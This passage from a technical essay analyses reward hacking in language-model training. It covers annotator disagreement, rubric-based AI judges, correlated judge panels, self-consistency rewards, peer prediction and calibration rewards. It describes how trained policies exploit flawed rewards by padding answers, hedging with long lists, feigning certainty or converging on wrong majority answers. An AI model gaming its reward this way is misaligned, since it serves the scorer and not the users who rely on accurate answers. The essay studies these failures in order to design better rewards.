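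There is better evidence for Gârbacea's claim that a reward model can't distinguish an evenly split vote from a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found almost exactly this when they tested several reward models. However, they examined only the scores and did not train a policy to see whether it would exploit them.

Disagreement could plausibly increase hacking. If people divide evenly over what an answer should say but share a mild preference for a certain style, their votes on content cancel out, leaving only the preference for style. The AlpacaFarm crowdworkers preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. If content made no difference, a Bradley–Terry model would turn these rates into reward gaps of 0.49 for length and 0.80 for lists (which can't be added together, since long answers often contain lists). On prompts where votes on content cancel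 out, changing the style would be the only way to earn more reward.

Even so, the policy wouldn't necessarily change its style more on contested prompts. If the reward adds a score for length to a score for content, and the two are unrelated in the reference policy, a KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^(0.49/β) on every prompt, whether or not people agree about the content. With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 130. The benefit could still differ, because better content could make up for the padding on agreed prompts, but there might be no such improvement on contested ones.

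### An experiment that could settle the question

No published study appears to have measured reward hacking separately on contested and agreed items. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes fairly close. Its method reduces rewards where annotators' ratings vary, to prevent over-optimisation there. But its authors wrote the annotations by hand, so they decided in advance where the disagreement would be.

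In a direct test, researchers would collect ten votes on each of a set of response pairs matched for topic, length and difficulty. They would count pairs with at least nine votes for one side as agreed, count those with a 7–3 split or closer as contested, and discard 8–2 splits. Under this rule, a pair that divides the wider population 60–40 would pass as agreed only about 5% of the time. Annotators should also record how strongly they prefer one response, so that the contested set contains real disputes and not just pairs of nearly identical responses.

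Some annotators should judge the same pairs again later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the typical annotator in the PRISM data set gave clearly different scores to more than half of the similar prompt-and-response pairs they rated. Without repeat judgements, a set of contested pairs could largely reflect individual annotators' inconsistency rather than disagreement between annotators.

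The experiment needs three training sets of equal size:

| Training set | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Agreed pairs | How much over-optimisation occurs without disagreement |
| Agreed pairs with votes flipped at random until they are as divided as the contested ones | The effect of noisier labels |
| Contested pairs | The additional effect of genuine disagreement |

Flipping about 39% of votes would turn a 95–5 split into 60–40. The researchers would train one reward model and one policy on each of the three sets, with the same algorithm, KL penalty and number of steps. They would test all three policies on new prompts, both contested and agreed, because behaviour learned from contested pairs could carry over to agreed ones.

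At several points in training, people who had not voted on the training pairs would compare each policy's responses with those of the starting model. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two win rates near 50% takes about 1,600 comparisons per policy (for 80% power at the 5% significance level). Dubois and colleagues paid roughly 30 cents per comparison, and at that rate each round would cost less than $500 per policy.

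The hardest part is deciding what counts as a worse response to a contested prompt, because the two sides apply different standards. One solution is to recruit judges from both sides and count a change as hacking only if the reward rises while both sides prefer the starting model's response. Padding an answer with repetition would probably count as hacking under this rule, but choosing one side's answer would not.

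If the policy trained on contested pairs starts to deteriorate earlier than the one trained on flipped votes, genuine disagreement gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the reward than noisy labels do. If the two start to deteriorate at the same time, and both before the policy trained on agreed pairs, the problem is noisy labels, and collecting more votes per pair should reduce it.

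## Rubrics, AI judges and agreement used as a reward

People can't score every rollout, so developers often have an AI judge do it. For prompts with no single checkable answer, such as requests for medical advice, they can give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that prompt. People who disagree about whether an answer is good may still agree about whether it mentions a drug's side effects. But a criterion can also be read in two ways, and the verdict doesn't show which reading the judge used.

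### From criteria to a reward

For each criterion k, the judge returns gₖ = 1 if the criterion holds and gₖ = 0 if it doesn't. The weight wₖ is positive for something a response should do and negative for something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as

R = (Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights) / Σ |wₖ|

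The result lies between 0 and 1, and GRPO treats it like any other reward. Take an invented rubric for someone who reports crushing chest pain:

| Criterion | Weight | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | +4 | no | yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | +2 | yes | no |
| Advises resting | +2 | yes | no |
| Recommends a home remedy | −2 | no | no |
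| Reward | | 0.6 | 0.6 |

X earns as much as Y without the one piece of advice that could save the user's life.

Some rubric systems let the judge decline to answer. *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), includes a "cannot assess" verdict, and the developer decides whether criteria that receive it are skipped or given no credit, partial credit or a fail. The verdict is meant for responses that contain too little information, so a judge that is confident in one reading of an ambiguous criterion is unlikely to use it.

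### A wrong verdict or a second reading

HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. One criterion, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is whether a response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. If a developer shortened this to "States clearly that the user needs emergency care", "clearly" could refer to the wording or to how quickly a reader would find the referral.

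| Response | "Clearly" means unmistakable wording | "Clearly" means hard to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Call 911 now" | met | met |
| Says "Call 911 now" after 2,165 characters of other advice | met | not met |
| Suggests "seeing someone soon" | not met | not met |

The second row is based on a response in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that first mentioned 911 just as late. A judge that passes the third response is wrong on either reading. A judge that passes the second applies one of the two readings, and if six in ten physicians would apply the same one, this case is equivalent to the earlier 6–4 item. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians split on 25.8% of HealthBench judgments about emergency referrals.

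A more accurate judge would fix the third row. To fix the second, someone has to decide what "clearly" means, for example by requiring the referral in the first two sentences. Until then, a judge that goes only by the wording gives the same score to a referral anywhere in the response. If other criteria reward extra advice, the policy scores higher by adding it, even before the referral. This is an error, and an exploitable one, only on the second reading.

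### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using one of two judges. They compared the judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, a panel that was not used in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% of both.

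Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They counted a new acceptance as incorrect if all three panel members rejected the criterion.

| Training judge | Incorrect share of new credits, medical | Incorrect share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
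| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of newly accepted criteria, weighted by importance, so 65% doesn't mean most of the policy's total reward was undeserved. But under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's reward levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score was still improving at the last check.

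Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the incorrect credits into three kinds. In 36%, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited the response with something it hadn't stated, and in 29% the judge accepted related content that didn't meet the criterion. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

The measure counts a credit as incorrect only when all three panel members reject it, so it leaves out any criterion that they read differently. It captures mostly plain mistakes, and the policy might also have gained reward from disputed readings that the researchers didn't count. The panel can be wrong too, and each setting had only one training run.

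### A strong judge with a poor rubric

A better judge still didn't produce better answers overall. A panel of three models compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

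Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics rewarded the wrong things. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether a response contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train on rubrics with different weights.

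*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its coverage of each HealthBench prompt's own detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered appropriateness, measured by physicians' criteria kept out of training, from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

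The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. Their full method also names failures that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. Adding up credit for separate criteria therefore explains part of the damage, but even the full method left appropriateness well below where it started.

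An AI model scored both measures, and other results in the paper show that such evaluations can depend heavily on the choice of judge. When shown pairs of science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90.3%. The two judges therefore led to opposite conclusions about whether training had improved the science policy.

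Training can also create disagreement between judges. Before medical training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, they split this way on nearly half. The policy had moved towards answers that one kind of judge accepts and another rejects, so a developer who measures disagreement only before training may underestimate it.

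### How judges decide contested cases

An ideal judge might declare a tie when people are evenly divided. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of responses from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and counted how often it picked a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses | 76.0% | 65.0% |
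| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The judge called more ties when people saw little difference between the responses. But on MultiPref it picked a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed, and on both data sets it did so at least as often when they disagreed most strongly.

The judge also favoured particular styles. When people were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, it chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it usually preferred one that recommended professional help, and it marked down plain statements that the model couldn't comply. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to those that asked which one the user meant.

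A policy trained with this judge could learn to comply more often and to stop asking questions back, although Zhang and colleagues didn't train one. It would probably learn some of the judge's preferences sooner than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in which researchers gave a judge a known bias and recorded when a policy began to exploit it. In one task, the policy began to exploit a bias for certain words around step 116, but a bias towards self-praise only around step 478. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones, so this fits the arithmetic experiments described earlier, in which triggers that appeared alongside correct answers spread more easily.

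Judges' accuracy on disputed rubric items is harder to determine. Across all cases, disputed or not, HealthBench's GPT-4.1 judge had a macro F1 of 0.709, a score that averages its performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas list its performance on cases where physicians disagree as an open question. The existing data can't answer it for most of those cases, because only two physicians graded them and they gave opposite verdicts. Any verdict from a judge matches one of the two physicians, so every judge scores 50% on these cases.

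The best published accuracies for AI judges were measured on clearer criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. On the rest, the best judges reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% for research reports and 89.4% for the work of coding agents. Two groups of human annotators agreed on 90.4% of the labels before resolving their disagreements. The judges' mistakes included accepting partial answers and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. Repeated votes from the same judge helped little beyond the first three to five, because repetition can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

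Judges also disagree more about some kinds of criteria than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports, and the models agreed on 78.5% of the criteria. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If judges disagree because a criterion is unclear, rewriting the criterion might help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into clauses, found the clauses the judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human ratings. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

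On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the judges' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.577 with the original rubric to about 0.646 after edits to the disputed clauses. With the control edits it was about 0.572, so the gain came from targeting the disputed clauses. The correlation between the judges' and experts' rankings showed no clear change. It shifted by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small change in either direction is possible.

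On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, the edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. On all three data sets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after edits to disputed clauses than after the control edits, but each difference could be due to chance.

One explanation is that the editor picks a reading and the judges adopt it. If the editor rewrites "states clearly" as "states anywhere in the response", all five judges may pass a referral that comes after 2,165 characters. Four in ten physicians still object, but the judges' votes no longer show the disagreement. A developer who wants to resolve it needs to ask physicians which reading to use.

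### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels of AI judges can share errors, just as ensembles of reward models can. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on ChaosNLI, the data set with 100 human votes per item. It counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the human majority, then used the average correlation between the judges' errors to calculate how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to. The calculation is another form of the earlier formula for averaging evaluators. On 1,000 items from one part of the data, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above about 2.6.

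The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of these items, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model was right on 70.7% of the items, slightly fewer than the majority vote.

It is questionable to call these verdicts wrong on items where people are divided. But ambiguity isn't the main cause, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimates that ten human votes are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. That estimate may be too high, because he simulated each human panel by drawing votes independently from an item's totals, which removes any habits that the same people share across items.

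Other studies find similar losses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6. Errors may overlap less on clear criteria. In Peng and colleagues' tests, three leading models shared only 16% to 21% of their errors. If that figure is the number of items both models in a pair got wrong, divided by the number at least one got wrong, the correlation between their errors is still roughly 0.2, and nine such judges would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

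On the 6–4 item, nine judges with the same taste could vote unanimously for A. In Kohli's data, disagreement among judges correlated at only 0.30 with disagreement among people, which limits any method that discards rollouts on which judges disagree. A policy trained with the panel's vote as its reward is rewarded for matching the judges' shared taste, and their unanimity looks like strong evidence that A is right.

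### Rewarding the policy's own majority

Some developers use agreement as the reward, with no judge or answer key. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the policy answers each question many times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Each rollout earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise (*TTVS*, 2026).

This can raise accuracy because a model's most common answer is often better than a single attempt. For example, a policy's most common answer might be right on 70 of 100 questions, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the right one 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. If training without labels makes it always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%.

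But accuracy on those 30 questions falls to zero, while the reward rises to its maximum on all 100. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in general, the probability of the policy's initially most likely answer converges to 1 under this reward, and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. To detect this, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tracks the majority-vote reward alongside a reward based on the true answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists proposed remedies, such as using external tools to check answers against evidence from outside the policy.

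The calculation for 100 questions treats each one separately, but a single network answers them all, so reinforcing an answer to one question can change the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) notes that several studies have reported eventual reward hacking or collapse. It attributes collapse to this coupling between tasks and derives a size threshold for training on many problems at once. In the extreme case, a policy that answers "1" to every question earns the full reward because its answers to each question always agree.

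On the 6–4 item, the majority vote is taken among the policy's own answers. If the policy answers A 60% of the time, A is the majority answer in about 93% of groups of 64 rollouts, so training pushes the policy towards A much harder than it would if a fresh annotator judged each rollout. If the policy starts by answering A only 45% of the time, B is the majority answer in about 75% of groups, and the policy will probably settle on B even though most annotators prefer A. The annotators' preferences affect the result only if the policy had already learned them.

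### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction also needs no answer key, but it doesn't simply pay for matching. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from economics, where researchers developed it to get honest reports from people whose answers nobody can check. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer, first without help and then after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant, called the source, receives

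ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The source earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if its answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 40%, and loses the same amount if its answer lowers that probability from 20% to 10%. The expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to predict their answers.

The argument for honesty depends on each participant having a private answer, and on participants and experts sharing the same beliefs about how those answers relate. The logarithmic score, like cross-entropy, is best on average when the stated probabilities are correct. If a participant reports something other than its private answer, the expert bases its prediction on the wrong information, which lowers the participant's expected score. So nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives participants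 a higher expected score.

However, participants might earn the same reward if they all swapped A and B and the expert expected this, because their answers would predict one another equally well. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion.

They also relax the assumption of shared beliefs, which is unrealistic when people or models have different outlooks. Honesty is still approximately the best strategy if there are many participants and experts, their beliefs are all drawn from the same population, and those beliefs don't differ too much. A panel of experts from one side of a dispute wouldn't meet these conditions.

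In the main training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. The scores came from an expert with only 135 million parameters, but this training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with experts more than 100 times smaller than the participants.

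The questions had checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles matters of taste. Because DPO used a fixed set of answers, the policy couldn't search for weaknesses in the scores as it trained.

On the 6–4 item, the score depends on what the expert expects. Suppose that 60% of the targets answer A and 40% answer B, and that the expert starts with one of three beliefs about the split:

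| Expert's initial belief | Average score for answering A | Average score for answering B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% choose A | 0 | 0 |
| Either 60% or 40% choose A, equally likely | +0.007 | −0.009 |
| Either 80% or 60% choose A, equally likely | −0.007 | +0.013 |

An expert that already knows the split learns nothing from one more answer, so neither answer gets a reward. In the second row, the reward favours the majority, as a vote would. In the third, the expert expects 70% to choose A on average, so B is more common than expected and gets a higher reward. A policy trained on these scores would move towards A in the second row and B in the third, even if every other participant had answered honestly. The gaps are small, but GRPO would enlarge them when it divides by the standard deviation.

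## Rewards that accept several answers or score a stated probability

Suppose a user asks how many people live in New York, and the answer key has only one figure. Six in ten annotators would give the city's population and four in ten the state's, and nothing in the question indicates which figure is in the key.

| Response | Average reward |
|---|---|
| The city's figure | 0.6 |
| The state's figure | 0.4 |
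| Both figures, if the verifier requires an exact match | 0 |
| Both figures, if the verifier looks for the key anywhere in the response | 1 |
| A question about which one the user means | 0 |

An exact-match verifier gives the most reward to a policy that guesses the annotator's interpretation and states it without qualification, while a lenient verifier rewards listing everything that might be in the answer key. Several recent reward designs are meant to avoid both results by storing more than one answer or by scoring the policy's stated confidence.

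### How a single key discourages doubt

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, measured how much a right-or-wrong reward discourages models from abstaining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with GRPO, comparing two rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 0 for "I don't know". The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with retrieved documents available to the model.

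| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Under the two-level reward, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance earn the same reward, so a group of rollouts that contains only these provides no training signal. If the group also contains a correct answer, training lowers the probability of admitting ignorance, and no group ever raises it.

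These models lacked knowledge, whereas the New York question has two good answers, and the three-level reward wouldn't help much there. A guess with a 60% chance of matching the key scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, more than the 0 for declining. Declining would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 1.5, and a user who asked about New York would gain little from "I don't know".

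### Storing every acceptable answer

*A²Search*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds missing answers to the key automatically, in four steps:

1. Five existing search models attempted each question 16 times.
2. The researchers discarded attempts that matched the stored answer. They also discarded all of a model's attempts at a question if none of them matched, on the grounds that the model probably couldn't solve it.
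3. Four language models checked whether the documents found in each remaining attempt supported its answer. An answer needed at least three votes. Two of the authors accepted 96% of a sample of such answers, compared with 64% when one vote was enough.
4. One of those four models then merged different wordings of the same answer.

This produced alternative answers for 19% of 49,938 training questions. The method also works on test questions. For example, one benchmark lists only "cholesterol" as the answer to a question about what the primary male hormone is derived from, but the evidence also supports androstenedione, the immediate precursor of testosterone.

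The second step couldn't add anything for about 13% of the questions, because none of the 80 attempts matched the stored answer. Some of those questions were probably just hard, but the same thing would happen if the stored answer were wrong or based on a reading that only the annotator had in mind.

Training then rewards the whole list of answers in a response. If the policy lists n answers, the key holds m, and h of them match, the score is

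AnsF1 = 2h / (n + m)

AnsF1 combines *precision* (h/n, the share of listed answers that are right) with *recall* (h/m, the share of stored answers that the policy listed). A properly formatted response earns 0.1 if no answer matches and 1 − 0.4 × (1 − AnsF1) if at least one does.

On four benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts, the 7-billion-parameter A²Search model averaged 48.4% AnsF1. ReSearch-32B, an earlier search model more than four times its size, averaged 46.2%. A fairer comparison is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same questions with only the original answers, which averaged 44.4%.

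Part of that four-point gain may come from hedging. These benchmarks store one answer per question. If two answers are equally likely to be the stored one, a model's expected AnsF1 is 0.5 for naming one and 0.67 for naming both. When Zhang and colleagues scored three attempts by the single-key model together, its deficit shrank to 2.4 points. Better evidence comes from AmbigQA, a benchmark where people wrote down the alternative answers. A²Search scored 48.1% there and the single-key model 44.6%, although neither had trained on it.

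### When a long list pays

AnsF1 penalises extra answers, but the reward built on it does so only mildly, because one match guarantees a score above 0.6. Suppose the answer key has one answer and the policy's list is certain to include it. The last column shows how probable the policy's best guess would have to be for naming only that guess to earn a higher expected reward.

| Answers listed | AnsF1 | Reward | Certainty needed to name only one |
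|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 64% |

A policy that is 60% sure of its best answer therefore gets more reward by listing ten answers than by giving only that one. If the reward were AnsF1, with zero for a miss, giving one answer would get more reward than listing ten whenever the policy was more than 18% sure of it.

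The trained model's behaviour partly fits this. It gave more than one answer to 47% of the questions in MuSiQue, the hardest of the four benchmarks for it, while the researchers' checks found alternative answers for only 19.7%. Those checks are strict and probably miss some real ambiguity. But the model gave more than three answers to about 7% of the questions, and those lists must have averaged about 11 answers if the published average of 2.26 per question is right. The reward doesn't distinguish between a question with several right answers and one the policy can't solve, and listing more answers raises the reward in both cases.

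*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses two rewards. The policy writes up to five interpretations of a question, each with its answer. If the answer key has several answers, the reward is recall, so extra wrong answers don't lower it. If the key has only one, the reward is precision, so adding a wrong answer to the right one halves it.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks. On ambiguous requests for database queries, it found every stored answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the same model after supervised training. On questions about a passage of text, it found them all 61.0% of the time, compared with 20.3%. But training with the precision reward had not stopped it from listing extra answers, and its precision on the clear questions about passages was only 40.7%, compared with 40.6% for the untrained model with the same prompt.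 It also overused the answer "Unknown", which is a correct stored answer for some training questions.

The mixture of training questions helps explain this. The policy gets no advance indication of which reward applies. Suppose it can't distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones, ambiguous questions have two answers, and it can always name the right answer to a clear question. The researchers repeated ambiguous questions until they outnumbered clear ones three to one, while only 11% of questions in the original passage data were ambiguous.

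| Share of ambiguous questions | Average reward for one answer | Average reward for two |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 11% | 0.94 | 0.56 |

When the researchers trained on the original mixture, precision on clear questions rose to 82.1%, but the model found every answer to only 15.5% of ambiguous ones. A real policy can partly recognise ambiguity, so the choice is less stark than in the table. Still, the developer's choice of mixture had as much effect as the reward formula on how often the model hedged.

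### Asking which reading the user means

A policy can also ask a clarifying question. If the reply always resolves the ambiguity and the developer subtracts a penalty c for asking, the policy earns 1 − c. Asking then earns more than guessing when c is below 0.4 for the New York question, and when c is below 0.05 for a question that 95% of people read the same way. A penalty of 0.2 would therefore encourage the policy to ask in the first case and answer directly in the second.

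In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning only to word the clarifying question. Their system handles requests such as whether a photograph was taken in the first or second half of the year, which may depend on the location. A separate classifier, trained on labelled examples, decides whether to ask, so the policy can't earn reward by asking about everything. Part of the policy's reward is +0.5 if the user's reply changes the final answer and −0.3 if it doesn't. This reward is flawed because a question also earns the 0.5 if it leads the system from a right answer to a wrong one.

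### Paying for an honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the single key but have the policy state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, that its answer is correct. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that its average is best when the stated probability is the true one. If the answer has a probability p of matching the key, the average reward is

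p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is therefore q = p, which earns p². Because p² rises with p, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to match. If the key has a 0.6 chance of being A and is otherwise B, the averages are:

| Response | Average reward |
|---|---|
| A, with confidence 0.6 | 0.36 |
| A, with confidence 1 | 0.20 |
| B, with confidence 0.4 | 0.16 |
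| A deliberately wrong answer, with confidence 0 | 0 |

The policy still answers A every time, as it would under an ordinary reward, but it no longer gains by sounding certain.

The last row shows why the choice of scoring rule matters. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared term, answering A with an honest confidence of 0.6 would earn

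0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

With a logarithmic penalty and a bonus of 1 for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 would score exactly 0, because the stated confidence matches the outcome. This would beat the expected reward for the policy's best answer whenever that answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus would lower the threshold but never remove it, because as the chance of being right, p, rises from zero, the expected logarithmic penalty at first grows faster than the expected bonus. The expected Brier penalty for an honestly stated confidence is p(1 − p), which never exceeds p, so a bonus of 1 is always enough to offset it. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scores also work with a suitable bonus.

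They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each one. Calibration error is again the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Measure | Untrained | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other benchmarks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
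| Calibration error, six other benchmarks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. The error remained large on other benchmarks, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Training a second model to predict whether the first was right worked nearly as well, with calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other benchmarks, but this approach requires running two models.

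Standard GRPO could undo the incentive for honesty. Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6, and two rollouts both answer A, one with confidence 0.55 and the other with 0.65. Their average rewards are equal, so training should favour neither. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. The more confident rollout therefore gets an advantage of +1 if the key is A and −1 if the key is B. Because the key is A 60% of the time, its average advantage is +0.2, and confidence drifts upwards. Damani and colleagues used a modified GRPO, and their low calibration error suggests that this was not a serious problem for them. A developer who adds a confidence score to an existing GRPO system should check for this drift.

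### Several answers, each with a probability

Under RLCR, the response still contains only one answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to lists. The policy gives K different answers, each with a confidence. Its reward is the number of answers that appear in the answer key, minus the average squared error of the confidences.

Suppose that K is 2 and that the key is A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise. Listing both answers always earns 1 for the match. Stating probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 brings an average penalty of 0.24, for a total of 0.76. Stating 1 and 0 brings an average penalty of 0.40, for a total of 0.60. The best response therefore gives both answers and the probability of each, so the user can see that B is a serious possibility.

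The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on medical diagnosis, on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and on short programming tasks. They compared each list with three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. The table shows the versions that don't state confidences.

| Task | Correct answers out of three, single-answer training | Correct answers out of three, list training | First answer correct, single | First answer correct, list |
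|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.62 | 0.79 | 50% | 42% |
| HotpotQA | 0.17 | 0.27 | 19% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.98 | 1.35 | 29% | 49% |

Asking the single-answer model for a list produced 0.67 correct diagnoses and worked less well than training a model to give one. But list training made the first diagnosis worse, which matters if a user reads only that one.

This reward does not penalize a wrong extra answer if the policy gives it a low confidence, and without confidences it never penalizes one. The fixed K limits padding by capping the answers at three, but it also forces the policy to give three when only one is right. A further reward requires the answers to differ, but a policy could satisfy it with small changes. In the paper's example of diverse programs, two of the three convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing mainly in the order of the steps and the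 names of the variables.

The confidences were also poorly calibrated. On HotpotQA, fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. They tended to add up to 1, and training didn't correct this. The model's calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with RLCR to give one answer.

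### Matching the key or matching people

A well-calibrated confidence is the probability that an answer matches the key. It equals the share of people who hold that answer only if the key is one randomly chosen person's answer. Suppose 60% of all suitable annotators would choose A and the policy has learned this. If one random annotator sets the key, the calibrated confidence in A is 60%. If the majority vote of 100 annotators sets it, the calibrated confidence is about 98%, because that vote would nearly always go to A.

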